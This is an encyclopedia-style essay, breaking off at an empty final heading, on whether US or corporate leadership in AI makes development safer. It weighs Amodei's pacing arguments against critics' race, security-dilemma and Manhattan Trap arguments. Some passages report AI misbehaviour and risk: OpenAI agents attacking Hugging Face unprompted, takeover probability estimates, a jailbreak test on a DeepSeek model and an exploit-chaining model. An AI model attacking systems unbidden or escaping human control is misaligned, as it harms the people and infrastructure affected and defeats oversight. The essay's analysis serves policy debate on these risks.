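# Whether Technological Leadership Makes AI Development Safer

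## What leading in AI means, and what safety is claimed to follow

Technological leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) means being ahead of other countries or companies in building AI systems, supplying them, using them or shaping how engineers make them. American officials and AI companies often present it as a condition for developing AI safely. In its simplest form, the claim is that a country or company should get ahead of its competitors and then use the time gained to be careful. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the United States should build a technological lead over China and then use it to put safety first. On this view, a developer without a lead must release what it has or lose its position.

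Critics object that pursuing a lead undermines the safety it is supposed to bring. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that races produce brittle systems by rewarding speed and shortcuts, and that knowledge about AI leaks so fast that a lead may disappear before anyone can use it. They still want the United States to lead, but in AI that is more reliable and safe as well as more capable. Some people therefore hold that a lead in capability makes AI safer, others that pursuing one makes it less safe, and others that the lead worth having is in reliability and standards.

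A lead here means the gap between the most advanced developer or country and the next, measured in months of progress or in resources such as chips. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To measure a lead in months, analysts take the follower's best model and count back to when the leader's models scored about as well. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used this method and put Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones in late 2026.

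### Four kinds of leadership

"Who leads in AI?" has no single answer. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, lists twelve things in which a country could be ahead, from cyber defence to technical education. Most of what governments and companies mean falls under four:

- **The best models.** The leader's systems score highest on tests of what AI can do.
- **The most computing power.** The leader has the most advanced chips and the data centres and electricity to run them. The AI company Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models.
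- **The widest use.** The leader's factories, hospitals, offices and armed forces have put AI to work.
- **Influence over standards and engineering practice.** Other countries and firms build, test and run AI the leader's way.

The US government wants to lead in all of these ways. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy, says the country must have the most powerful AI systems and lead in applying them. It adds that American chips, models and applications should become the "gold standard" worldwide.

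The United States and China lead in different areas. According to an essay in The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, American companies have the best models and roughly seven times China's computing power. The essay says China has more electricity, having added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020 against roughly 200 in the United States, and has better coordinated efforts to bring AI into the whole economy. The American government itself named slow adoption, above all in large established organisations, as the bottleneck at home.

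How much China's advantages matter is less certain. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that power cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. She also warns that commentators often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. The evidence for China's lead in using AI is weaker than the evidence for the American lead in models, because coordinated efforts to spread AI don't show how widely people use it. A large lead in one area also doesn't necessarily produce a large lead in another. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about sixteen times as much computing power as China, more than double the essay's figure, but still finds American models only half a year ahead.

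### Which harms a lead could prevent

Safety means that AI systems do not cause serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of control. In an accident, a system fails at its job and causes harm that nobody intended, as when a medical tool recommends the wrong dose. In misuse, someone uses a working system to do damage, for instance by breaking into a power company's network. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

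Security means protecting AI systems and their surroundings against theft, attack and unauthorised action. The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without its maker's supervision.

A lead can help with one of these harms and worsen another. On misuse, the White House reasoned in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, full text in the AGORA database of AI policy documents) that dangers in American frontier models are probably a "preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. If so, a government that tests the leader's models for their use in cyberattacks or weapons gains some months to prepare defences. But the leader has also created the danger earlier, and its model is the one that thieves most want. In a commentary on the plan, LawAI, a legal research organisation,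 endorsed the view that AI companies are not equipped to protect their weights and technical secrets from China. A successful theft would wipe out the lead and give the model to people whose use of it its makers cannot monitor.

With accidents, the follower may even have an advantage, because it can learn from failures that the leader meets first.

The claim that leading makes AI safer is hardest to defend when the danger is loss of control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are carefully preventing. Bauschard, who quotes him, finds this contradictory because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but treats the same systems as obedient instruments of a state when discussing China. If the leader cannot control its own system, being first only means losing control first. A national lead therefore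 addresses the fear of misuse by a rival government more directly than the fear of uncontrollable AI. It helps with the second only if the leader takes more care than the follower would have taken in its place.

### Having a lead and seeking one

Having a lead is different from seeking or widening one, which takes money, staff and time that could have gone elsewhere. A developer six months ahead could spend three months on tests and still be in front, but it has a reason to skip them if it wants to be nine months ahead.

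Amodei relies on the position when he argues for pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is technically possible. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese ones, so he also wants that lead to be as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington who reasoned the same way how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer, and she inferred from the policies they favoured that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Without a stopping point, the leader never reaches the second step of the plan, which is to turn to safety.

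How a leader widens its lead also matters. Developing faster requires haste at home, but slowing the follower through export controls on chips or measures against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) does not. Pacing also differs from holding back a finished model for safety testing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that delaying a release does not by itself slow the growth of capability inside the company.

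A lead between countries also differs from a lead between companies. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones, but the best American company is only two weeks ahead of the next. If that company stops for three months to test a model, it loses its lead even though the country keeps its own. Something like this is realistic, since Arbel and Tokson observe that AI companies change places on the leaderboards every month. A national lead may therefore give no single company time to be careful. To use the lead for safety, the companies would have to slow down together, by agreement or because the law required it. Otherwise they may fall into a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because its rivals do. Some companies hope instead for a race to the top, in which rivals copy one developer's safety practices.

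### Trade-offs, standards and reliability engineering

Much of this reasoning assumes a safety-speed trade-off, in which time and effort spent on safety slow progress in capability. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, assumed this trade-off when he said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", where what AI systems pursue doesn't fully match what people want from them (quoted in Arbel and Tokson).

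The size of the trade-off is uncertain. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by "maybe 1-2%". This is a rough guess, and it excludes a halt to AI development on the grounds that most people who discuss one want China to join it. Some safety work might even help a country in the race. The White House argued in the Action Plan that engineers' poor understanding of how models work makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake, so safety research could open up uses as well as prevent harm.

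A formal standard is a technical specification or procedure that a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has approved after its participants reached consensus. A de facto standard is a practice that becomes the norm because a dominant firm or market uses it, as happened with the typewriter keyboard layout. Popularity alone does not make a de facto standard safe. Publishing a formal standard does not ensure that anybody follows it, so many industries rely on conformity assessment, which uses testing, auditing or certification to check whether a product or organisation meets the standard.

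Reliability is how consistently a system does what it should across repeated runs and changed conditions. A model that can solve very hard problems is still unreliable if it succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next. Reliability engineering is the discipline of finding and reducing such failures, and four of its methods matter most here.

Redundancy means adding a second component that takes over when the first one breaks, as a twin-engined airliner can fly on one engine. It works only if the two do not fail for the same reason, so a second copy of the same AI model adds little. In failure analysis, engineers trace a breakdown back to its causes, or work out what would happen if each part broke, so that they can change the design.

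Testing means running a system many times under many conditions, including deliberate attack, before and after release. In incident reporting, operators record and share failures and near misses so that others can fix the same fault before it hurts someone. These methods require time, staff and a willingness to let other people see failures, but they don't require having the most powerful model.

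### How US policy joined leadership to trustworthy AI

On 11 February 2019 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it government policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's leading position in AI research and use. One stated reason was that, as a leader, the country could shape the worldwide development of AI in line with American values. The order also called for technical standards to make AI systems less vulnerable to attack. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to plan the government's role in developing standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems".

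NIST delivered its plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI*, in August 2019. It counted accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security as parts of trustworthiness. Some standards already existed in eight of the nine areas NIST surveyed, but in the ninth, trustworthiness, work had only begun. NIST judged that safety and risk management also needed more research before good standards were possible. It warned that a standard written too early may fit the technology badly, while one written too late may fail against products that already dominate the market.

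In these documents, NIST held that American leadership depends on active government work on standards, and that trust speeds the adoption of AI. On this view, trustworthy technology would help the country to lead. NIST did not argue that having the most capable models would make AI trustworthy.

US policy continued to pair AI leadership with protections for the public after a change of president. In 2023, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which aimed to promote both. Donald Trump revoked the order, including its safety reporting requirements for AI companies, soon after he returned to office in January 2025.

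The Action Plan followed in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". In its introduction, the White House asserted that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". This makes standards a result of leadership, the reverse of NIST's 2019 argument, and these standards are largely de facto ones that spread with American products. An order of the same month, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), accordingly made worldwide adoption of American technologies and standards a goal in its own right.

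Trustworthiness was less prominent in the plan. The introduction used the word "trustworthy" in a passage about ideological bias, and the White House presented regulation mainly as an obstacle to leadership. But the plan also recommended many measures familiar to reliability engineers, such as research into why models behave as they do, better evaluations, and preparation for AI incidents.

Later orders linked AI leadership to more than one kind of security. In December 2025, Trump declared in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI leadership would promote "national and economic security and dominance". This claim is about the country's power, and it could be true even if AI accidents became more common. In June 2026, he signed an order that linked AI leadership to the defence of government computer systems, according to the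 White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

### The questions of fact

Values play some part in this dispute, since people differ over how bad it would be for a rival government to lead. But much of it turns on things that evidence can settle, at least in part:

- Do developers with a comfortable lead take more care, or do they use it to go faster still?
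- How quickly do followers catch up, and how much of their progress do they owe to the leader? If they owe a great deal, a leader that slows down also slows them, and caution costs less than it seems.
- Do AI systems become more reliable and harder to attack as they become more capable?
- Did the countries and firms that led in earlier dangerous technologies have fewer accidents, and did their lead last?
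- Do safety standards reduce accidents where industries adopt them, and would AI developers change what they do because a standard told them to?

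## The case that a lead makes AI development safer

Dario Amodei and his company, Anthropic, have set out the fullest recent case that a lead makes AI safer. It contains four independent arguments. They argue that a lead gives the leader time for safety work, and that a leading company can draw its rivals into better practices. They also argue that researchers can learn things from the newest models that they can't learn from older ones, and that democracies would control the technology better than authoritarian states would. The US government also wants the lead, but its officials talk mainly about national power.

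### Time that the leader can spend on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that a leader can stop for tests and still be in front. He thought the greatest danger would come from a tight race in which each side abandons caution because it fears the other, and that every month of lead would therefore help.

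Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes two ways a close race weakens safety. Companies feel pressure to release models sooner and skip prudent tests, and governments put off safety rules for fear of falling behind. A wide lead would ease the pressure on both companies and governments.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) explained that he would use the time a lead provides to slow the rate at which companies improve their models. Two developments had persuaded him that this was necessary. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which had made progress much faster since the summer. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more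 capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other ways he would use the time: better day-to-day operations, more testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

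If a country slows its AI development, the effect on its lead depends on what its rivals do. ChinaTalk argues that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, because they learn so much from American models. The American lead would therefore shrink by less than the length of the delay. Theft would shrink the lead further, so Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, wants to use some of the time to protect American companies against espionage. He also thinks the United States should rely on its advantage in computing power to stay ahead while it proceeds cautiously, because its lead in research is only a few months.

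A lead has not been enough to make slowing down feel possible. The United States was already ahead of China in July 2026, when 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The US lead may have been too small to ease the pressure, or much of the pressure may have come from competition among American companies, which a national lead does not reduce.

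For this reason, Amodei relies on agreements as well as on the lead. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, he describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. If the two countries agreed to pause, neither would need a lead to gain time. The argument from time therefore matters most if negotiations with China fail.

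### A race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei also relies on a race to the top, which he distinguishes from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

A leading company is supposed to make the industry safer in several ways. It can publish safety methods that other companies adopt, and detailed risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. Its responsible practices can also attract staff. When recruits tell Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, that they chose the company because of a particular practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Pressure from customers and the media sometimes has the same effect.

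The evidence for this is Amodei's own experience as an employer. It concerns his rivals' interest, which may not lead them to change what they do. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, likes the method but worries that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice that mattered little to them, giving the other company a false idea of what recruits want.

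The method also depends on rivals competing for the same people. American companies compete with each other for researchers, but Chinese companies compete with them much less. Qian reports that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She puts pay at the leading Chinese developers at roughly an eighth of the American level. An engineer's reasons for choosing Anthropic over OpenAI therefore put little pressure on a company in Beijing.

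In the same essay, Amodei admits to "a real tension". He says the race to the top works better for the leading company, which has more power to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the method still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

Critics say that a company pursuing a lead makes its rivals hurry, which leaves everyone less time for safety. Amodei accepts that being ahead has this effect even when the leader is careful. The benefit of the leader's example must then outweigh the harm from the haste, which also uses up some of the time that the lead was supposed to provide. His footnote further weakens the case for being first. If a company can influence its rivals from second place, then first place is worth having only for the extra influence, which must be weighed against the extra acceleration.

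Amodei doesn't measure either effect. He says that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz reads the admission more harshly. He says Anthropic is racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) so that it can also race to the top, and is encouraging others to do both. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

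Someone who thinks those standards are nearly good enough could reasonably accept it. The size of the acceleration matters too. If other companies would have moved almost as fast without Anthropic, its presence at the front does little harm.

### What only the newest models can teach

People proposed a pause in AI development as early as 2023. Amodei thinks it made little sense then, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares research on their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers build it badly.

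A company that develops the most capable AI models can examine them first, with full access to their weights and training. Researchers elsewhere must wait until they have a comparable model or work with whatever access the owner allows.

This is a good reason for safety researchers to work with advanced models, but a weaker reason to want a long lead, because a company a few weeks behind can study nearly the same behaviour. Amodei himself uses the point to explain why slowing down has become worthwhile. Once a model is capable enough for researchers to learn from it, they need time to study it, and the next model can be delayed.

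The lessons may also go out of date. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks Amodei relies too heavily on evidence from current models. If AI systems take over AI research, several years of progress could happen in one. The resulting systems might work so differently that experiments on today's models reveal little about them. Developers would then learn more from several shorter delays, one at each new level of capability, than from a single long one.

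### Which country leads

Anthropic argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for developing and using it. It wants elected governments to shape those rules, and it fears the Chinese Communist Party most because the party is the authoritarian government best able to use frontier AI. Authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the population. AI could do that work, which would remove a limit on their power.

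In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. Mozilla used it to fix more security bugs in Firefox in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

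These are fears about what a hostile government would do with AI that works as intended. Anthropic also offers evidence that Chinese developers take less care:

- Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results of safety evaluations as of 2025. None had published evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American models.
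- Chinese developers often publish the weights of their models, which allows anyone to remove the safeguards.

The large gap between 94% and 8% shows weaker protection against misuse, but it comes from one Chinese model. The count of published evaluations is harder to interpret, because a company may run tests without publishing the results. None of this evidence shows that a Chinese developer would be more likely to lose control of its systems, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company. Anthropic competes with the developers it criticises, so it stands to gain from the export controls it recommends.

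The argument also depends on democracies using the powers they have. In November, Amodei proposed five principles for an American law on frontier AI, including mandatory testing and a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. The proposal suggests he thinks American law still needs substantial changes.

### What the US government wants the lead for

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the relationship with China on AI, said in June 2026 that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He ranked this risk above people's worries about safety and unemployment, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *美财长大放厥词*).

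Bessent went further in September, telling an audience in Washington, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying that the United States can't pause because China won't. President Trump also opposed calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down*. Mint's *'Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI'* adds that Trump called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy".

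Bessent and Trump value the lead because it gives the United States power over China. Amodei wants it partly so that American companies can slow down without falling behind. Trump, however, sees the need to keep the lead as the reason not to slow down. If his government sets the policy, the United States could widen its lead without gaining any time for safety.

The administration pays some attention to safety. Bessent told a House committee that it had spent six months on a plan to speed up innovation with safeguards in place, and that it was aiming for "the optimal growth rate", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Amodei says the White House's accord with AI companies recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, seemed to accept after Mythos that companies must release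 the most dangerous new models in stages, according to Dean Ball's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*. But releasing a model in stages does not slow work on the next one.

Bessent and Anthropic agree on one way a lead could help safety, which is by strengthening the American position in talks with China. Bessent said in June that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. The two governments have since set up a dialogue in which they exchange methods for testing models and inform each other of serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

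A country with a lead did get talks, though it is hard to know whether the lead was the reason. According to 凤凰网, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman gave a different reason in May, saying that two major AI powers should work together on developing and governing the technology.

### How long a lead would have to be

Greenblatt estimates how much a lead might reduce the risk of a takeover by AI systems that do not share human aims. He puts the overall chance of a takeover at about 40%. If Anthropic were three months ahead and used the time to build powerful AI more carefully, he thinks the chance would still be about 20%. He expects the chance to be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years spent well on safety, but he gives no figure and doubts that anyone will have such a lead.

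These numbers are one researcher's judgement and are not based on an experiment or formal model. The difference between 40% and 20% does not measure the effect of the three months alone, because the 20% figure also assumes that Anthropic is the company in front. The estimate does show that someone can believe a lead helps and still think a short one leaves a very high risk.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead about that long, 12 to 24 months. The present lead is six or seven months. ChinaTalk adds two months because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for a while before release, but even then the lead is much shorter than Amodei hopes for.

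In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks even two years would be too short. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

Lifland also estimated how much time Amodei's proposals would gain. One proposal would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland's forecasting model suggests that if companies did this for every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay these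 milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if companies kept it up throughout. All these figures are very uncertain. They suggest that the United States could adopt the longer wait and stay ahead of China even if China did not slow down at all, but the delay would be only a few months, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

A leader also can't use its whole lead to slow down without losing the other advantages the lead was supposed to bring. Suppose the United States were 18 months ahead and slowed down by 18 months. It would reach the most dangerous stage of development level with China, in the close race that Anthropic warns against, and with no advantage in negotiations. A leader therefore needs a lead long enough to do the safety work and still be ahead afterward.

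Qian objects that nobody has said how large a lead would cover both. She thinks the answer depends more on fear than on measurements. Chinese models have consistently scored below American ones on tests, but commentators then point to other Chinese strengths, such as talent, electricity or data. She finds that many of these are exaggerated or matter little to frontier models. Only about 1.1% of the web is in Chinese, for example, so Chinese and American companies train their models on largely the same text. She warns that if people can always name another Chinese strength, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

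Her sources reply that any widening of the lead helps. The people she met in Washington said a wider lead would make the United States more comfortable about slowing down, and Amodei wrote of "breathing room". This explains why a longer lead is better than a shorter one, but not how long a lead is enough to start slowing down. A fair reply is that nobody can honestly give a figure, because nobody knows how long alignment will take.

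The objection applies less to Amodei than to the government, since he wants companies to begin slowing down with the lead they already have. Trump also says the United States is ahead but still opposes any slowdown.

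## The case that pursuing a lead makes AI development more dangerous

Critics of the AI race think that the effort to get ahead creates much of the danger that people hope a lead will reduce. At its strongest, their case has four steps:

1. When one country declares a race, its rivals work harder so as not to fall behind.
2. Harder work brings each new level of capability sooner, which leaves less time for safety work before the next one arrives.
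3. With less safety work, a catastrophe becomes more likely.
4. The catastrophe would fall on every country, whichever one caused it, so the winner could lose as much as anyone.

The first step is an empirical claim about how governments and companies behave. The second depends on how much AI progress speeds up with extra effort, which is also an empirical question, but the loss of time then follows by arithmetic. The third assumes that safety researchers would make good use of more time. The fourth holds for some dangers but not others. If AI systems took control away from people everywhere, every country would be affected, but a faulty medical tool harms only the patients of hospitals that use it.

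### Talk of a race

In 2017, Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set a goal of global leadership in AI by 2030. By 2019, Putin's view was common in the world's capitals, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the American security think tank CNAS.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of the story that there is one. Their examples were conflict and cutting corners on safety and governance. They accepted that the story had some basis in fact, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and countries were announcing ambitious goals.

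A false claim that a race is under way can start one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains how this might happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. If one country rushes to build AGI, its rival may conclude that it must rush too or face domination. The rival may also wrongly conclude that the first country would never have agreed to hold back. Contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection made the same point about race talk in general, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

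Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their weights. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still found it far from clear that China was racing to superintelligence. They saw less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and no public sign that Chinese leaders were trying to get there first. American policy was also inconsistent, since Washington had let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

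This evidence supports the critics by suggesting that a race is avoidable, but it also weakens their case. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan in July 2025. If China still wasn't racing fifteen months later, American declarations had not yet had the effect that the first step predicts. Rendall and colleagues, however, say only that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

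### Less time at each level of capability

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate how haste affects safety research by supposing that racing doubles the speed of AI development. Each generation of models then lasts half as long, so researchers have half the time to study it and to use it as an assistant in their own work. They get new models earlier, but they have done less safety work by the time AI reaches any given level of capability than they would have without the race.

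The doubling is a simplifying assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure. Money could also make up for some of the lost time. If a race attracted twice as many safety researchers and they could divide the work, they might get as much done. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the reverse, because fierce competition gives developers a reason to move people and AI systems from safety work to capability work.

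A race also makes safety tests less useful. A developer is safe as long as its models stay below the highest level of capability it knows how to handle, and much safety research consists of tests that show when a model is close to that level. These tests help only if the developer can stop when a model gets close, and a developer that feels it must not lose the race will continue regardless of the results.

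Besides research, the necessary work includes passing laws and reaching agreements between rival governments, both of which take time. Better AI may help people deliberate, but it can't speed these processes up very much. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe that advanced AI could cause, including misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that competition pushes people to rely on. Technical work on alignment would remove only one of the five, a takeover by AI whose goals conflict with people's.

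### Why the winner could lose too

In most races, a reckless competitor harms mainly itself. But loss of control over very capable AI would harm everybody, so a country's own caution isn't enough to protect it.

This gives even bitter rivals a reason to help each other with safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think a country that finds a good alignment method should give it away for the same reason. A leader could do this without slowing down or waiting for a treaty.

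However, a self-interested government may not hold back even when the catastrophe it risks would be shared. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example that weakens its own argument. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that considers domination by China at least as bad as human extinction will build, because 10% is less than 20%.

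The fourth step depends partly on values, because someone who regards extinction as far worse than domination could reach the opposite answer from the same figures. The physicist Arthur Compton took that view of the first atomic test, which some feared might destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

The danger also adds up across countries. If two governments each took an independent 10% risk of losing control, the chance that at least one of them lost control would be 19%.

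### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one country's efforts to protect itself make another country feel less safe. The second country responds with efforts of its own, and both end up in more danger than before, even if neither wanted to attack.

American supporters of a lead mostly describe it as protection against domination by China, but Chinese officials may see the chips and data centres behind it as preparations to dominate their country. Some Americans have given them grounds for this view, including Dario Amodei. Katzke and Futerman quote his call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and his hope for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

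AI makes the dilemma worse because governments can't count it as they count planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments might therefore disagree about which is stronger and go to war, each expecting to win.

The country that is behind would have most to fear if AI threatened its nuclear weapons. A government deters attack by being able to strike back. It would lose that ability if its rival's AI could find its submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down every missile, and it might attack before that happened.

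Rendall and colleagues have doubts about how likely such a war is, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because bombing a nuclear power's data centres is enormously risky. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could keep nuclear forces safe even from superintelligence. They consider an attack more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status is already in dispute.

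### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman named their argument after the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme for AGI. Katzke and Futerman accept its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give the country that built it enough of an advantage to overpower states that lacked it, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that such a valuable prize makes racing for it dangerous in three ways.

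**War.** A rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has good reason to stop the project by force. It might not attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no need to race. The racing country could try to hide its progress, but the data centres it needs are very large and hard to conceal. If the rival holds off because it expects to win, the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. Better protection against spies doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to attack.

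**Loss of control.** A country could gain a decisive advantage from AI only if its systems improved too fast for rivals to keep up. Improvement that fast would also leave the developer very little time to work out how to control the new system. Losing control of that system would be worse than losing control of any other, because it could defeat every army.

**Concentration of power.** The few people who controlled such a system could dominate their own country as well as others. An American victory might then end the democracy it was supposed to defend, particularly if the developers had worked in secret and without public debate.

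The argument does not require an estimate of how likely loss of control is. A supporter of racing could object that a leader might gain a decisive advantage slowly, by pulling further ahead each year. Katzke and Futerman answer that the leader's rivals would see this coming and have years to copy the technology or intervene.

The argument is weaker against more modest aims. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the United States can keep a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence. Their argument does not apply to a government whose aim is for its hospitals and factories to use AI first.

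Amodei's plan is harder to classify, since he wants a large lead in frontier models so that he can slow down. Rendall and colleagues examined an earlier version of that plan, Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal to use part of a lead to work on alignment. They think it could work only if China did not attack before the United States had finished and the American government cared enough about safety to use the time. They see little sign that the Trump administration does.

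### Technologies without a finish line

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that if superintelligence is far off and AI is an ordinary though very important technology, there is no race to win. Thomas Edison and Henry Ford got rich, but America did not come to rule the world through electricity or cars, and every developed country now has both. A country two years behind in AI would have slightly worse AI, just as America's enemies had slightly less stealthy planes after it invented the stealth bomber.

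A country either had nuclear weapons or did not. Alexander thinks AI would be like that only in a fast takeoff, where a system improves itself so quickly that a small lead becomes an overwhelming one. But then nobody would have time to correct the system's faults between versions. He therefore accuses some people of being inconsistent when they dismiss alignment on the grounds that AI is just another technology, then refuse any delay on the grounds that there is a race to win.

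Combined with Katzke and Futerman's argument, this is a problem for supporters of racing, because finishing second does little harm if progress is gradual, and finishing first may be a disaster if it is sudden.

Writing before GPT-5, Alexander doubted that a fast takeoff was likely because computing power was often scarce. AI systems have since begun to help build their successors, so a fast takeoff is now harder to rule out. A country can also suffer from being behind even if the race has no finish line, for instance if a hostile government gets a model like Mythos Preview first. Alexander accepts that AI might decide a badly timed war.

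His argument gives governments a reason not to hurry, but it does little to slow companies. Companies compete for customers and investors, and they can cut corners to win them even if the competition never ends.

### If rivals race anyway

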